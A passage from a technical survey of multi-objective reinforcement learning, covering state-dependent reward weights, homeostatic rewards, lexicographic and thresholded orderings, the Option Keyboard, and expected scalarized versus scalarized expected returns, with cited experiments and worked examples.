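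Weighting rewards avoids both errors, but it lets the agent influence which weights apply. Suppose a robot earns one point for each unit of energy it takes in, or five if its battery is below 20%. It then earns more by letting the battery run down before it charges, even though the designer wanted to keep the battery from running low.

### Internal needs

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin developed as a model of how animals meet their bodily needs, removes this incentive. The state includes internal levels h_i, such as energy and water, and each has an ideal level h_i\*. The distance from the ideal is called the drive, and the reward is the reduction in drive. In a simple version with squared distances,

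D(h) = Σ_i (h_i\* − h_i)² and r_t = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1}).

An animal that is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water has a drive of 4² + 1² = 17. Eating one unit of food lowers the drive to 10, which earns a reward of 7, while drinking one unit of water earns only 1. When the animal is one unit short of each, a unit of either earns the same reward. The marginal weight of each need is the slope of the drive, which grows in proportion to that need's deficit, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule for the weights.

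Running down a reserve no longer pays. If the animal goes from no deficit to a food deficit of 4, it loses 16 points on the way down and can regain only those 16 by eating. Without discounting, the rewards of a whole run add up to D(h₀) − D(h_T), where T is the last step. That creates a different problem, since an agent that starves for most of the run and eats at the end scores as well as one that stays fed. Discounting solves it. With γ below 1 and no end to the run, the sum becomes

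D(h₀) − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γᵗ⁻¹ D(h_t),

so the agent does best by keeping its deficits small throughout.

A designer can also state only the final purpose and let the agent learn which need should come first, as Liu and colleagues did with survival. Their agent chooses actions using values calculated as if the current weights were fixed, although the weights change over time. But the survival reward depends on what actually happens to the agent, so the network that sets the weights can learn to choose ones that lead to good actions despite this error.

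### Rankings that change by region

Wray and colleagues' rule for the tired driver ranks the objectives instead of weighting them, and the ranking depends on the region of the state space. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A strict ranking would reject a large reduction in fatigue to save one second of driving time, so they also give each objective i a slack δ_i, the amount of that objective the agent may give up to improve lower-ranked ones.

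Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, treats one region at a time and holds the values of all other regions fixed:

1. It computes the best achievable value for the region's top objective.
2. In each state, it discards every action that falls short of the best one by more than η_i = (1 − γ)δ_i.
3. It repeats this for the next objective, using only the remaining actions.
4. It moves to the next region, and goes round all the regions until the values stop changing.

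The factor 1 − γ accounts for small losses adding up over many choices. If every choice loses η_i, the discounted total loss is η_i/(1 − γ) = δ_i. With γ = 0.9 and a slack δ_i of 10 seconds, each choice may lose at most one second.

Such a plan can differ from any that fixed weights produce. Wray and colleagues construct an example with four states in which their method chooses "stay" in all four. In two of the states, a weighted sum allows this only if the first objective's weight is exactly 1/3, and in the other two only if it is exactly 2/3.

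Wray and colleagues tested the method on street maps of ten American cities. At each intersection, the agent chose a road and whether to switch on self-driving, which was available only where the speed limit was at least 30 miles an hour. An attentive driver became tired with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent prioritized travel time when the driver was attentive, with a slack of 10 seconds, and reducing fatigue when the driver was tired. On a map of central Boston, the plan sent attentive drivers along a direct route and tired drivers along a longer one where the car could drive itself. For New York, the largest problem, with 3,608 states, planning took about 4.5 hours on a CPU, compared with 4 hours for a weighted sum. Running the method on a GPU cut its planning time to about 9 minutes. They did not measure how much time or fatigue their plans saved compared with a weighted sum.

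The method's main weakness is at the borders between regions. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only if the regions settle one after another, for example because the region containing the goal does not depend on the rest. When it converges, no region can improve its result by changing only its own plan, allowing for slack. The overall plan may still be poor, since two regions might both gain if they changed together.

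Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, show that the border problem can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a warehouse robot puts speed first on dry floor and safety first on slippery tiles. On dry floor, it takes the short route across the tiles. Once on the tiles, it steps back to the nearest dry floor, intending to go around. Speed comes first there, so it returns to the tiles, and the cycle repeats. Either plan would get the robot to its goal if the same ranking applied everywhere.

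Rustagi and colleagues start with such plans, one for each context, and join them. They then check whether the agent can reach the goal from every state. If it can't, they keep the actions for the more important contexts and recompute the others, starting with the least important context and moving up only as far as necessary. The designer must therefore rank the contexts as well as the objectives. The ranking of contexts also determines what the agent does on a road that is both in a city and under construction.

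The methods were compared in three simulated settings, with five versions of each and 100 trials. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-by-region planning | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Envelope Q-learning | 62.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Joined plans, no repair | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Joined plans, repaired | 100% | 100% | 100% |
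| Joined plans, repaired, contexts inferred from an expert | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

The first row is Rustagi and colleagues' adaptation of the 2015 method, so it may understate how well that method performs. Comparing the third and fourth rows is more informative because they differ only in the repair. In five trials on a real wheeled robot, the joined plans without repair never reached the goal.

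In the last row, the agent had to infer which context applied where from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert. Its plans passed the check, which requires only that the chance of reaching the goal is above zero, but in the taxi setting it reached the goal in only 62.8% of trials, with large variation between versions. Rustagi and colleagues add that someone still has to decide which objective should come first in each context, which is partly an ethical choice.

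### Objectives that stop counting once they are good enough

A ranking can also change when the agent has enough of something. Under thresholded lexicographic ordering, the designer gives every objective except the last a minimum level t_i. The agent compares actions by

min(Q_i(s,a), t_i),

beginning with the top objective and moving down the list to break ties. Above the threshold, more of an objective makes no difference, so its marginal weight is zero.

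Setting a threshold on one objective before maximizing another lets a designer reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. In the mining example, no weights selected the mixed site, which yields one tonne of each mineral. If the agent must collect at least one tonne of iron and then as much copper as possible, it chooses the mixed site, because the iron site and the mixed site both meet the threshold and the mixed site has more copper.

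Learning the values is harder, as *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) explains. The original method, from 1998, learned the capped values directly, which can badly bias a neural network's estimates. A 2011 version learned the full values and capped them only when choosing an action. But it learned each objective's value as if that objective would decide all later actions, so its estimates were too high, like those of the separate learners at the fork. Dornheim's correction follows *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018). When the agent estimates the value of a lower-priority objective, it considers only later actions that satisfy the thresholds of higher-priority objectives. Dornheim also gave the thresholds to the network as an input, so one network could learn the policies for all of them.

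Dornheim tested this on an image version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure. After 250,000 training steps, the new method found 98% of the solutions, averaged over ten runs. A weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions, or 20%. An earlier deep-learning method with thresholds found 66%, even though the experimenter had used knowledge of the solutions to choose its thresholds. A single network trained for all thresholds first found the full set after about 61,000 steps, compared with 142,000 for separate networks.

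In a second test, the agent controlled a simulated press that forms steel cups. It set the holding force five times per cup, aiming for even walls and low material use, while friction varied randomly. The threshold method again covered the whole range of trade-offs, but the weighted sum found only solutions near the two ends of that range, even with four times as many practice runs.

The method requires rewards with thresholds to arrive only at the last step, as they do in both tests. Suppose instead that the agent collects water along the way and needs 10 units. If it has 8 and can still get 5, its value estimate is 5, because the estimate covers only future rewards. That is below the threshold, so the agent keeps collecting water after it has enough. To avoid this, it must keep track of accumulated rewards. It may therefore need the reward signal even after training, as *Multi-objective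 Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe earlier methods for learning with ranked objectives as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. They report that agents trained this way sometimes fail to reach their goal, and they propose improving the policy directly instead.

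### Modules weighted by urgency

Methods that use regions or thresholds need someone to set the boundaries. In *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017), the agent instead learns how urgent each objective is. A separate network, or module, learns the Q-values for each objective and rescales them so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The agent adds each action's scores across the modules and takes the action with the highest total.

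Tajmajer uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner facing a wall to show why fixed weights can fail when priorities depend on the state. For turning left, going straight and turning right, the collision module's scores are 0, 0.6 and 1, and the cleaning module's are 1, 0.5 and 0. With equal weights, the totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives into the wall, although the collision module scores turning right highest and the cleaning module scores turning left highest.

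The solution is to multiply each module's scores by a decision value, which is high when rewards or penalties for its objective are near:

D_i(s) = E[Σ γᵏ |r_i|]

The method rescales this to a number between 0 and 1. If the decision values near the wall are 0.9 for collisions and 0.3 for cleaning, the totals are 0.3, 0.69 and 0.9, and the robot turns right. The user can multiply the decision values by fixed priorities and change those priorities after training.

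This definition is flawed because it assumes that the agent follows the module's own policy. Under that assumption, a perfect collision-avoidance module would never hit anything, so its expected penalty and urgency would be zero even beside a wall. In Tajmajer's simulations, however, the decision value did rise near walls, perhaps because the module learned from the whole agent's experience, which included collisions.

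The experiments compared agents with and without decision values in a simulated room with dirt, obstacles and charging areas. Tajmajer trained six agents of each kind for a million steps, then tested them with ten sets of priorities for 100 runs each. Tajmajer concluded that decision values helped to preserve performance in seven of the nine cases where the priorities differed from those in training. But this conclusion is based on each agent's change from its own score under equal priorities, and under equal priorities the agents with decision values had a lower average total reward (−75.9 against −38.5).

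Decision values improved total reward in only four of the ten settings, and cleaning had the highest priority in three of those. With all the priority on cleaning, for example, the total was −293.3 with decision values and −543.4 without. Decision values make the weights depend on the state, but they still multiply separately learned values, so both errors in those values remain.

### The Option Keyboard

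The Option Keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2019, also applies changing weights to learned values, but it learns the weights from the results. It starts with a set of stored policies and the vector of values Q^π(s,a) for each policy π. An agent with fixed weights w could take the action that maximizes w·Q^π(s,a) over all actions and stored policies. The Option Keyboard replaces w with a function ω(s), which chooses a new weight vector at every step:

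a = argmax_a max_π ω(s)·Q^π(s,a)

The name comes from a comparison with a piano, in which the stored policies are keys and a weight vector is a chord. An outer learning process trains ω on the reward the agent actually receives, so the weights can compensate for values based on the wrong future, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

The method depends on which policies are stored. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, give an algorithm for choosing them:

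1. Learn one policy, for example for equal weights.
2. Train ω to handle many different weightings with the stored policies.
3. Look for a weighting under which some action would still earn more than the one the keyboard selects. If there is one, the stored policies cannot express the best behaviour.
4. Learn a new policy for such a weighting, discard any that have become redundant, and repeat until step 3 finds nothing.

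If every learning step succeeds, the result is optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives and never needs more stored policies than the convex hull contains.

Alegre and colleagues also proved that the keyboard can solve problems whose reward is not a weighted sum, provided that the best action in each state is also best under some fixed weights. These weights may differ from state to state. For example, an agent that must collect all items of one type before any of another can follow the policy for the first type until none are left, then switch to the policy for the second.

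Some sets of state-dependent reward weights do not meet this condition. In a version of their counterexample, four actions lead to final states with reward vectors (0,0), (1,2), (2,1) and (1,1). The designer's weights are (1,0) in the first state, (−1,−1) in the second and third, and (1,1) in the fourth, so the weighted rewards are 0, −3, −3 and 2. An ordinary agent that learns from these rewards picks the fourth action. The keyboard cannot pick it, because (1,1) is the average of the other three vectors. Whatever weights ω assigns in the starting state, the fourth action's score is the average of the other three scores, so at least one of them is higher.

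By contrast, state-dependent weights on rewards can produce any state-based scalar reward if the reward vector depends only on the state and is never zero, as Alegre and colleagues also show. The method is then as general as writing such a reward function by hand, though a scalar reward may not always be enough.

In experiments with 15 random seeds, the keyboard came close to the best possible performance in Minecart with only two or three stored policies. In another test, a robot arm had to move a block, with two to eight target locations as objectives. The keyboard's lead over a method that keeps the weights fixed during a run grew with the number of targets, even though half of the keyboard's training budget went to ω. The keyboard also solved the nonlinear test, which was the two-item task on a 10 × 10 grid. An earlier method that also switches weights solved it too but learned more slowly,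 and a standard agent trained from scratch failed.

The learned weights are harder to interpret than a designer's rule. In a highway task that rewarded speed and driving in the right-hand lane, the car followed a speed policy for ten steps while that lane was occupied, changed lanes under a second policy, and returned to the first at step 20. An observer can follow this sequence, but the weights behind it do not represent priorities. They can even be negative for an objective that the designer wants more of, because ω can use any weights that make the stored policies produce the right action.

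## Applying utility to each run (expected scalarized returns)

If a designer makes an agent's priorities depend only on the current state, the agent has the same priorities every time it reaches that state. Under expected scalarized returns (ESR), its priorities also depend on the rewards it has already received during the run.

The usual argument for ESR is based on medical treatment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a treatment plan with two objectives, a full recovery and mild side effects. A plan might cure half of its patients but give them severe side effects, and leave the other half comfortable but ill. On average it does moderately well on both objectives, but no patient gets that average result. Each patient goes through the treatment once, so the plan's value to them depends on how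 likely each combination of outcomes is and how good that combination would be for them.

ESR also makes sense with a single objective, where the utility function expresses an attitude to risk. If utility is the square root of the return, a guaranteed return of 4 has a utility of 2. A coin toss between 0 and 9 has a higher average return, 4.5, but its expected utility is 1.5. Vamplew and colleagues list this kind of risk-aware learning as one benefit of extending the utility-based approach to single-objective problems.

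Applying utility to each run requires deciding what counts as a run. Mertens and colleagues imagine a company that each day assigns three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances. On the most toxic task, the most skilled employee receives an average dose of 17.5 units a day, and the next most skilled receives 28. In their model, harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and at around 400 units in a month. If a run is a day, the most skilled employee should always do that task, but over 30 days this adds up to 525 units. If a run is a month, the agent has to keep track of how much each person has already received.

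### Why the Bellman equation fails

The ordinary Bellman equation ignores the past because rewards add up. If an agent has already earned 10 points, every possible continuation starts from the same 10 points, so they cannot change which continuation is best. With a nonlinear utility function u, they can. Let R be the vector of rewards accumulated so far. Then, in general,

max E[u(R + future rewards)] ≠ u(R) + max E[u(future rewards)].

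Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example in which utility is the product of two returns and the agent chooses between continuations that yield (1,1) and (10,0). The first is better if the agent has accumulated nothing so far, since the utilities are 1 and 0. If it already has (0,10), the second is better, since the totals are (1,11) and (10,10), with utilities of 11 and 100.

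Similarly, the best action in the three-action example changed from Middle to Right once the agent had already collected (2,0). If the agent has x units of the first objective and none of the second, the product is 16 + 4x for Middle and 9 + 9x for Right, so Right is better once x exceeds 1.4. A Markovian policy must behave the same way on both sides of that threshold, because the state is the same.

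The best action can also depend on the time left. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé describe a cook who has to catch fish at a river and then gather wood in a forest before the evening. The utility is the number of fish the cook can grill, and each fish takes two pieces of wood. With five steps left and two fish in hand, the cook should leave for the forest, because one step of walking leaves four steps to find four pieces of wood. With no fish, the cook should keep fishing for another step or two. Applying the utility function to each step's reward would not help, because no single step yields both fish and wood, so every step would score zero.

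Taking the past into account can also make an agent reckless. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) mentions investment bankers before the 2008 crash, who had guaranteed salaries but bonuses that depended on their returns. Suppose a bonus requires a profit of 10. A banker with a profit of 8 should accept a safe gain of 2. For a banker with a profit of 2, the safe gain would not earn a bonus, but a coin toss that wins or loses 10 would give an even chance of one. An ESR agent with this utility function would also gamble after a loss.

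### Adding the past to the state

The usual repair is to put the accumulated rewards, and the number of steps left, into the state. Peng, Tian and Fain prove that an extended Bellman equation holds for this augmented state. Without discounting, it is

V(s,R,t) = max_a E[V(s′, R + r(s,a), t − 1)], with V(s,R,0) = u(R).

Here t is the number of steps left. The agent computes the utility of every possible final total and works backwards from those utilities.

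For example, a taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. In each step it can serve a ride, worth (1,0) in A and (0,1) in B, or drive to the other neighbourhood. Utility is again the product. With nothing earned and three steps left, the taxi should serve a ride in A. With one ride earned and two steps left, it should drive to B, because a second ride in A would leave too little time to reach B and serve a ride there. The taxi is in A both times, but the augmented state differs, so the policy can choose a different action.

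So far, all the utility arrives at the end of the run. In *AETDICE*, whose algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, Kim and colleagues spread it over the steps. If F is the utility function, a step that adds r to the accumulated rewards R earns the payment

F(R + r) − F(R).

Write R₀ = 0, R₁, R₂, … for the accumulated rewards after each step and G for the final return. When the payments are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

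[F(R₁) − F(R₀)] + [F(R₂) − F(R₁)] + … + [F(G) − F(R_{T−1})] = F(G) − F(0).

F(0) is the same for every plan, so maximizing the expected sum of these scalar rewards also maximizes the expected utility of the run. The rewards are defined on the augmented state, so standard single-objective algorithms apply there. The homeostatic agent's reward for reducing its drive has the same form, with F equal to minus the drive.

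In the two-day mine example, F is the smaller of the two tonnages. An owner who goes to the iron site first and the copper site second receives rewards of 0 and 3. The copper site would have given 0 on the first day, because there was no iron in stock. Two days at the mixed site give a reward of 1 each. Giving the full utility as a single reward on the last day would produce the same totals, but Kim and colleagues prefer rewards at each step because they give the learner more frequent feedback.

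If the designer discounts rewards, the agent must discount each reward before adding it to R, then add up the resulting scalar rewards without discounting them again. The sum of logarithms is minus infinity while any objective is at zero, which Peng, Tian and Fain avoid by using ln(R_i + 1).

Marginal weights are the first-order version of the payment. For a small reward r,

F(R + r) − F(R) ≈ Σ_i (∂F/∂R_i) r_i,

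where the slopes are those at R. The approximation can be poor for large rewards, as the three-action example shows. Let F be the product of the two returns, which ranks these certain outcomes in the same order as the sum of logarithms. At (2,0), its slopes are 0 for the first objective and 2 for the second.

| Action | Reward | First-order estimate | Left out by the estimate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
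| Left | (9,1) | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Middle | (4,4) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Right | (1,9) | 18 | 9 | 27 |

In this case the estimates rank the actions correctly. When the agent has collected nothing, however, both slopes are zero, so the estimate is zero for every action, although the payments are 9, 16 and 9. Even if every reward is small, the agent must plan with the weights that will apply when each reward arrives. If it assumes that the current weights will last, it makes the same mistake as the agent that walked to the wrong room.

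### Learning from complete runs

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé proposed what they believed to be the first learning algorithm for ESR, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG). Ordinary policy gradient methods let the agent complete a run, then make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. EUPG uses the utility of the whole run instead. If R_t⁻ is the return before step t and R_t⁺ the return from step t onwards, the algorithm minimizes

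L = −Σ_t u(R_t⁻ + R_t⁺) log π(a_t | s_t, R_t⁻, t).

Past rewards therefore enter twice, once in the utility and once as an input to the policy π. The experiments removed each in turn and averaged the results over 16 repetitions. In the fish-and-wood task, policies did much better when they received past rewards as an input. A version that left past rewards out of the utility learned slightly faster at first but soon stopped improving, and the full method slowly overtook it. In a random problem with 100 states and four objectives, including past rewards in the utility was essential, but giving them to the policy made little difference to final performance.

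EUPG gives every action in a run the same score, so a good action in a run that ends badly becomes less likely along with the bad ones. The 2023 actor-critic of Reymond and colleagues, MOCAC, addresses this with a critic that estimates how likely each future return vector is. It divides the range of each objective into N levels and gives a probability to each combination z. The expected utility of being in state s at step t with accumulated rewards R is then

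Σ_z p(z | s) u(R + γᵗz),

and an action becomes more likely if this number rises after it. The critic has to keep N^d probabilities for d objectives. With 11 levels, that is 121 for two objectives and 161,051 for five.

*Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (Peng, Pauwels and Baier, 2025) replaces this distribution with a single number, the final utility, which a critic predicts from the state and the accumulated rewards. The method evaluates an action by comparing the average of the critic's predictions for later steps of the run with the critic's prediction before the action.

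They tested the new method on a 13-step version of the fish-and-wood task, in which attempts to catch fish succeed with probability 0.25 and attempts to find wood with probability 0.65. It reached a utility of 1.4, compared with about 1.3 for MOCAC in the same experiment. But MOCAC reached 1.4 in its original paper, so this test does not show a better final result, though the new method has fewer settings to tune. The new method also beat both older methods in a game with two parallel tracks, each of which gives rewards for one objective. In this game, a move sometimes takes the agent along the wrong track.

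### Planning with a model

An agent that has a simulator of its environment can instead plan afresh before each action. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues adapt Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible actions and outcomes by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current situation, the agent moves down the tree. At each decision it picks the action with the highest v/n + C√(ln N / n). Here v is the total utility of the earlier simulations that used the action, n is their number, N is the number of visits to the decision, and C sets how much the agent explores.
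2. When it reaches a decision with an untried action, it adds that action and one simulated outcome to the tree.
3. It simulates the rest of the run with random actions.
4. It adds the simulated rewards to the rewards it has really received, applies the utility function to the total, and credits the result to every action on the path.

The method differs from ordinary tree search in the fourth step, where ordinary tree search would credit the actions with future rewards only. When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average utility and plans again from the new situation.

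To explore, a second version instead keeps several estimates of each action's expected utility. After each simulation, it tosses a coin for each estimate to decide whether to include the new result. The agent draws one of these estimates at random for each action and follows the action with the highest draw. If it has little experience with an action, the estimates vary widely, so it will sometimes draw a high one and try the action again. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues used EUPG as a benchmark and report that both versions outperformed the best earlier ESR methods.

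Peng, Tian and Fain offer a guarantee as well. Their planner, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), applies the extended Bellman equation backwards from the last step. Since accumulated rewards could take endlessly many values, RAVI rounds each one down to a multiple of α. If the utility function is smooth, meaning that a small change in rewards causes only a small change in utility, then a fine enough α brings the resulting policy as close to the optimum as the designer wants. For S states, A actions, T steps and d objectives, the running time grows in proportion to

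S² · A · (T/α)^d.

With 100 steps and α = 1, the planner may have to process about 10,000 accumulated reward vectors for two objectives and 10 billion for five. Much of the work can run in parallel, and the planner ran about 560 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. A companion algorithm learns the model by exploring, and its running time also grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Some of this computational burden may be unavoidable. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Peng and Fain, 2022) shows that maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even approximately and even when the agent can store its estimates in a table. The RAVI guarantee is compatible with this result because it requires a smooth utility function and treats the number of objectives as fixed.

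The main experiment used a simulated taxi on a 15 × 15 grid with 100 steps per run. Passengers waited in two to five queues, and each queue was a separate objective. The table shows Nash welfare, calculated here as the geometric mean of the returns and averaged over ten random initializations.

| Queues | RAVI | Q-learning with past rewards | Best policy for each queue in turn | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
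| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum scores zero because it leaves at least one queue without service, which makes the product zero. Across utility functions and environments, RAVI had the highest score in 19 of 22 comparisons. One exception was the two-queue taxi with utility equal to the return of the worst-served queue, where RAVI scored 3.0 and the policy that served each queue in turn scored 4.1. An exact planner would score at least as high as that policy, so the cause may be the experiment's coarse rounding (α = 1).

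These environments had no randomness, so the results show that remembering past rewards helps. They do not show how well the planner avoids unreliable outcomes, which matters most to the patient.

### When the utility function is unknown

All of these algorithms require the utility function in advance. If the user has not settled on one, the agent can prepare a set of policies for the user to choose from later. Under ESR, the agent cannot choose these policies by comparing their average returns. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between the criteria with two lotteries and a user whose utility is x₁² + x₂².

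| Lottery | Possible returns | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4,3) or (2,3), half the time each | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| Second | (1,3) with probability 0.9, (10,2) with probability 0.1 | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The first lottery has the higher average for both objectives, so it Pareto-dominates the second. Yet the second is better for this user under ESR, because squaring the returns makes the rare return of 10 very valuable. An algorithm that discards every policy whose average returns are dominated would discard this user's best option.

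The proposed solution compares whole distributions. For a single quantity, X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y if

P(X > z) ≥ P(Y > z) for every z.

In other words, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given level, so anyone who prefers more to less has no reason to choose Y. ESR dominance extends this comparison to return vectors and also requires the better policy to be strictly more likely to exceed at least one vector. Neither lottery dominates the other, because the first is more likely to give more than 1 unit of the first objective, but only the second can give more than 4.

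The ESR set consists of the policies that remain after this comparison. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues also developed an algorithm that learned the set in two bandit problems, where a run consists of a single choice. Röpke and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 with the distributional undominated set, which contains every policy whose return distribution is not dominated by another policy's. They also defined a smaller, convex version that is sufficient for risk-averse users.

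Such a set can be much larger than the Pareto front. A policy that dominates another in distribution also has at least as high an average, but the reverse is not true, so comparing distributions eliminates fewer policies.

Another 2023 method, DPMORL, generates many nonlinear utility functions and trains a policy for each. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that DPMORL scales poorly because it stores a full network for every utility function and the networks share nothing. Their method uses one network for all the utility functions. It divides the space of possible returns into a grid, calculates the average utility in each cell, and uses these averages to strengthen or weaken the network's connections. The policy can then adapt to a new utility function much as a weight-conditioned policy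 adapts to new weights. The method improved on the baselines in standard test environments. However, the grid has r^d cells for r divisions and d objectives, so the description of the utility function grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

They aim to let users change nonlinear preferences as well as weights. For example, a commuter who insists on a comfortable ride may accept a rougher one in an emergency. They argue that only ESR makes sense here, because a good run under one utility function cannot make up for a bad run under another.

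### Observing rewards after training

An ordinary agent needs rewards only during training, but an ESR agent usually needs them afterward too, because the accumulated rewards are part of its state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* points out that this matters little in video games or online trading, where the same reward signal remains available. It is a bigger problem for robots, because engineers may measure rewards during training with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers that would be expensive to install wherever the robot works. If one of these sensors fails, an ESR agent can no longer follow its policy properly, even if it still observes everything else.

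There are exceptions. In a deterministic environment, the agent can work out the accumulated rewards from its own actions. If rewards arrive only at the last step, there is nothing to track before then.

The best plan can depend on whether the agent will observe its rewards. Suppose utility is the smaller of two returns and the agent has two routes. On the risky route, the first step yields (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to add either (4,0) or (0,4). The safe route always yields (3,3). If the agent observes the first reward, it can add the other one and get a utility of 4 every time. Otherwise it has to guess, and gets 4 or 0, which averages 2, so it should take the safe route and get 3.

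One remedy is to train a reward model, which predicts the reward from the state and the action. On the risky route it would predict the average first reward, (2,2), which never occurs. An agent trained on true rewards and then given this prediction would still take the risky route and average a utility of only 2. The note therefore recommends using the model's predictions during training too. The agent then expects a utility of 2 from the risky route and correctly chooses the safe one.

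But this remedy can fail. If the agent could also add (2,2) in the second step of the risky route, the reward model would predict a total of (4,4) and a utility of 4, so the agent would prefer the risky route to the safe one. The actual total would be (6,2) or (2,6), with a utility of only 2. The error comes from applying the utility function to an average of past rewards, which ESR is supposed to avoid. A designer could prevent it by giving the policy only the predicted rewards as input but scoring each training run by its true rewards, which are available until training ends.

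## Applying utility to the average over runs (scalarized expected returns)

Scalarized expected returns (SER) suit a firm that processes thousands of jobs a day. It pays one electricity bill for all of them, and one slow job hardly matters if the average delay stays low. The firm cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so its agent should maximize the utility of these averages, u(E[G]).

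Some contracts set goals of this kind. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) mentions communication networks that guarantee a customer a minimum data rate and a maximum share of lost data.

Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, applies a nonlinear utility to the average waiting time in each lane at a traffic light. The utility function weights the lanes in order of their average wait, with the largest weight on the longest. The set of weights is fixed, but the lane that gets each weight can change as the averages change. At a simulated crossing with eight lanes, this agent's average wait was 427.05 time steps, 1.5% longer than the 420.72 for an agent that minimized the overall average, but it spread the waits much more evenly across the lanes.

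### Counting visits

Under ESR, the agent can use the Bellman equation again once it adds the accumulated rewards to the state. That is not enough under SER, because the value of a reward also depends on what happens in other runs. In the three-action example, the value of choosing Right depends on how often the agent chooses Left, and the current run doesn't contain that information.

The agent can instead optimize how often it takes each action in each state. Let d_t(s,a) be the probability that it is in state s at step t and takes action a. These probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. Without discounting, the average return is

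E[G] = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} d_t(s,a) r(s,a).

The probabilities must be consistent with the environment. At the first step, they must match the distribution of starting states. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σ_a′ d_{t+1}(s′,a′) = Σ_{s,a} d_t(s,a) P(s′|s,a).

These constraints and the average return are both linear in d. If u is concave, u(E[G]) is therefore a concave function of d, and maximizing it is a convex optimization problem, in which every local maximum is also global. This argument does not work for the action probabilities, because the average return is not linear in them. For example, if the agent has to turn left at two forks to reach a room, its chance of getting there is the product of two probabilities.

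The agent can recover its policy from the solution by dividing how often it takes each action in a state by how often it reaches that state. If it reaches a state in 40% of runs and goes left there in 10% of all runs, it should go left with probability ¼ in that state. This policy needs no record of past rewards, although it may need to randomize.

### Moving the weights from run to run

In the three-action example, the marginal weights are equal at the optimum, (5,5), but equal weights give Left and Right the same score. An agent that always kept the weights equal could therefore choose Left every time and get (9,1).

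Instead, the agent can recalculate the marginal weights after each run from its average return so far, which gives more weight to the objective that lags behind. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted score.

| Run | Action | Average so far | Marginal weights | Best action for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | (9, 1) | 0.11 and 1 | Right |
| 2 | Right | (5, 5) | 0.20 and 0.20 | Left or Right |
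| 3 | Left | (6.33, 3.67) | 0.16 and 0.27 | Right |
| 4 | Right | (5, 5) | 0.20 and 0.20 | Left or Right |

If the agent always breaks ties in favour of Left, its average after an odd number of runs n is (5 + 4/n, 5 − 4/n), with a utility of log(25 − 16/n²). After nine runs, this is already log 24.8.

This agent chooses deterministically, so each run is entirely Left or entirely Right, and the two balance only in the average over runs. The gradient method described earlier changes the action probabilities gradually, so it can settle on a single policy that chooses Left and Right with probability ½ each. But an agent that switches fully to the best action under the current weights has to keep updating the weights, because neither of the policies it switches between is optimal.

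Both methods need a good estimate of the average. Suppose an agent follows the even mixture and estimates its utility from batches of two runs. Half of the batches contain one Left and one Right, which gives log 25. The others contain two of the same, which gives log 9. The mean estimate is log 15, below the policy's true utility of log 25. Small batches therefore underestimate a concave utility.

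### Lagrange multipliers

A firm may find it easier to state requirements than a utility function. For example, it might want as much throughput as possible while keeping average power use below a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes the average V₀ of one reward while keeping the average V_i of each other reward at or above a level c_i. The usual approach combines them into one score, the Lagrangian:

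V₀ + Σ_i λ_i (V_i − c_i)

The Lagrange multipliers λ_i are weights that the algorithm adjusts. After a stretch of experience in which reward i averaged r̄_i, the update is

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − η(r̄_i − c_i)),

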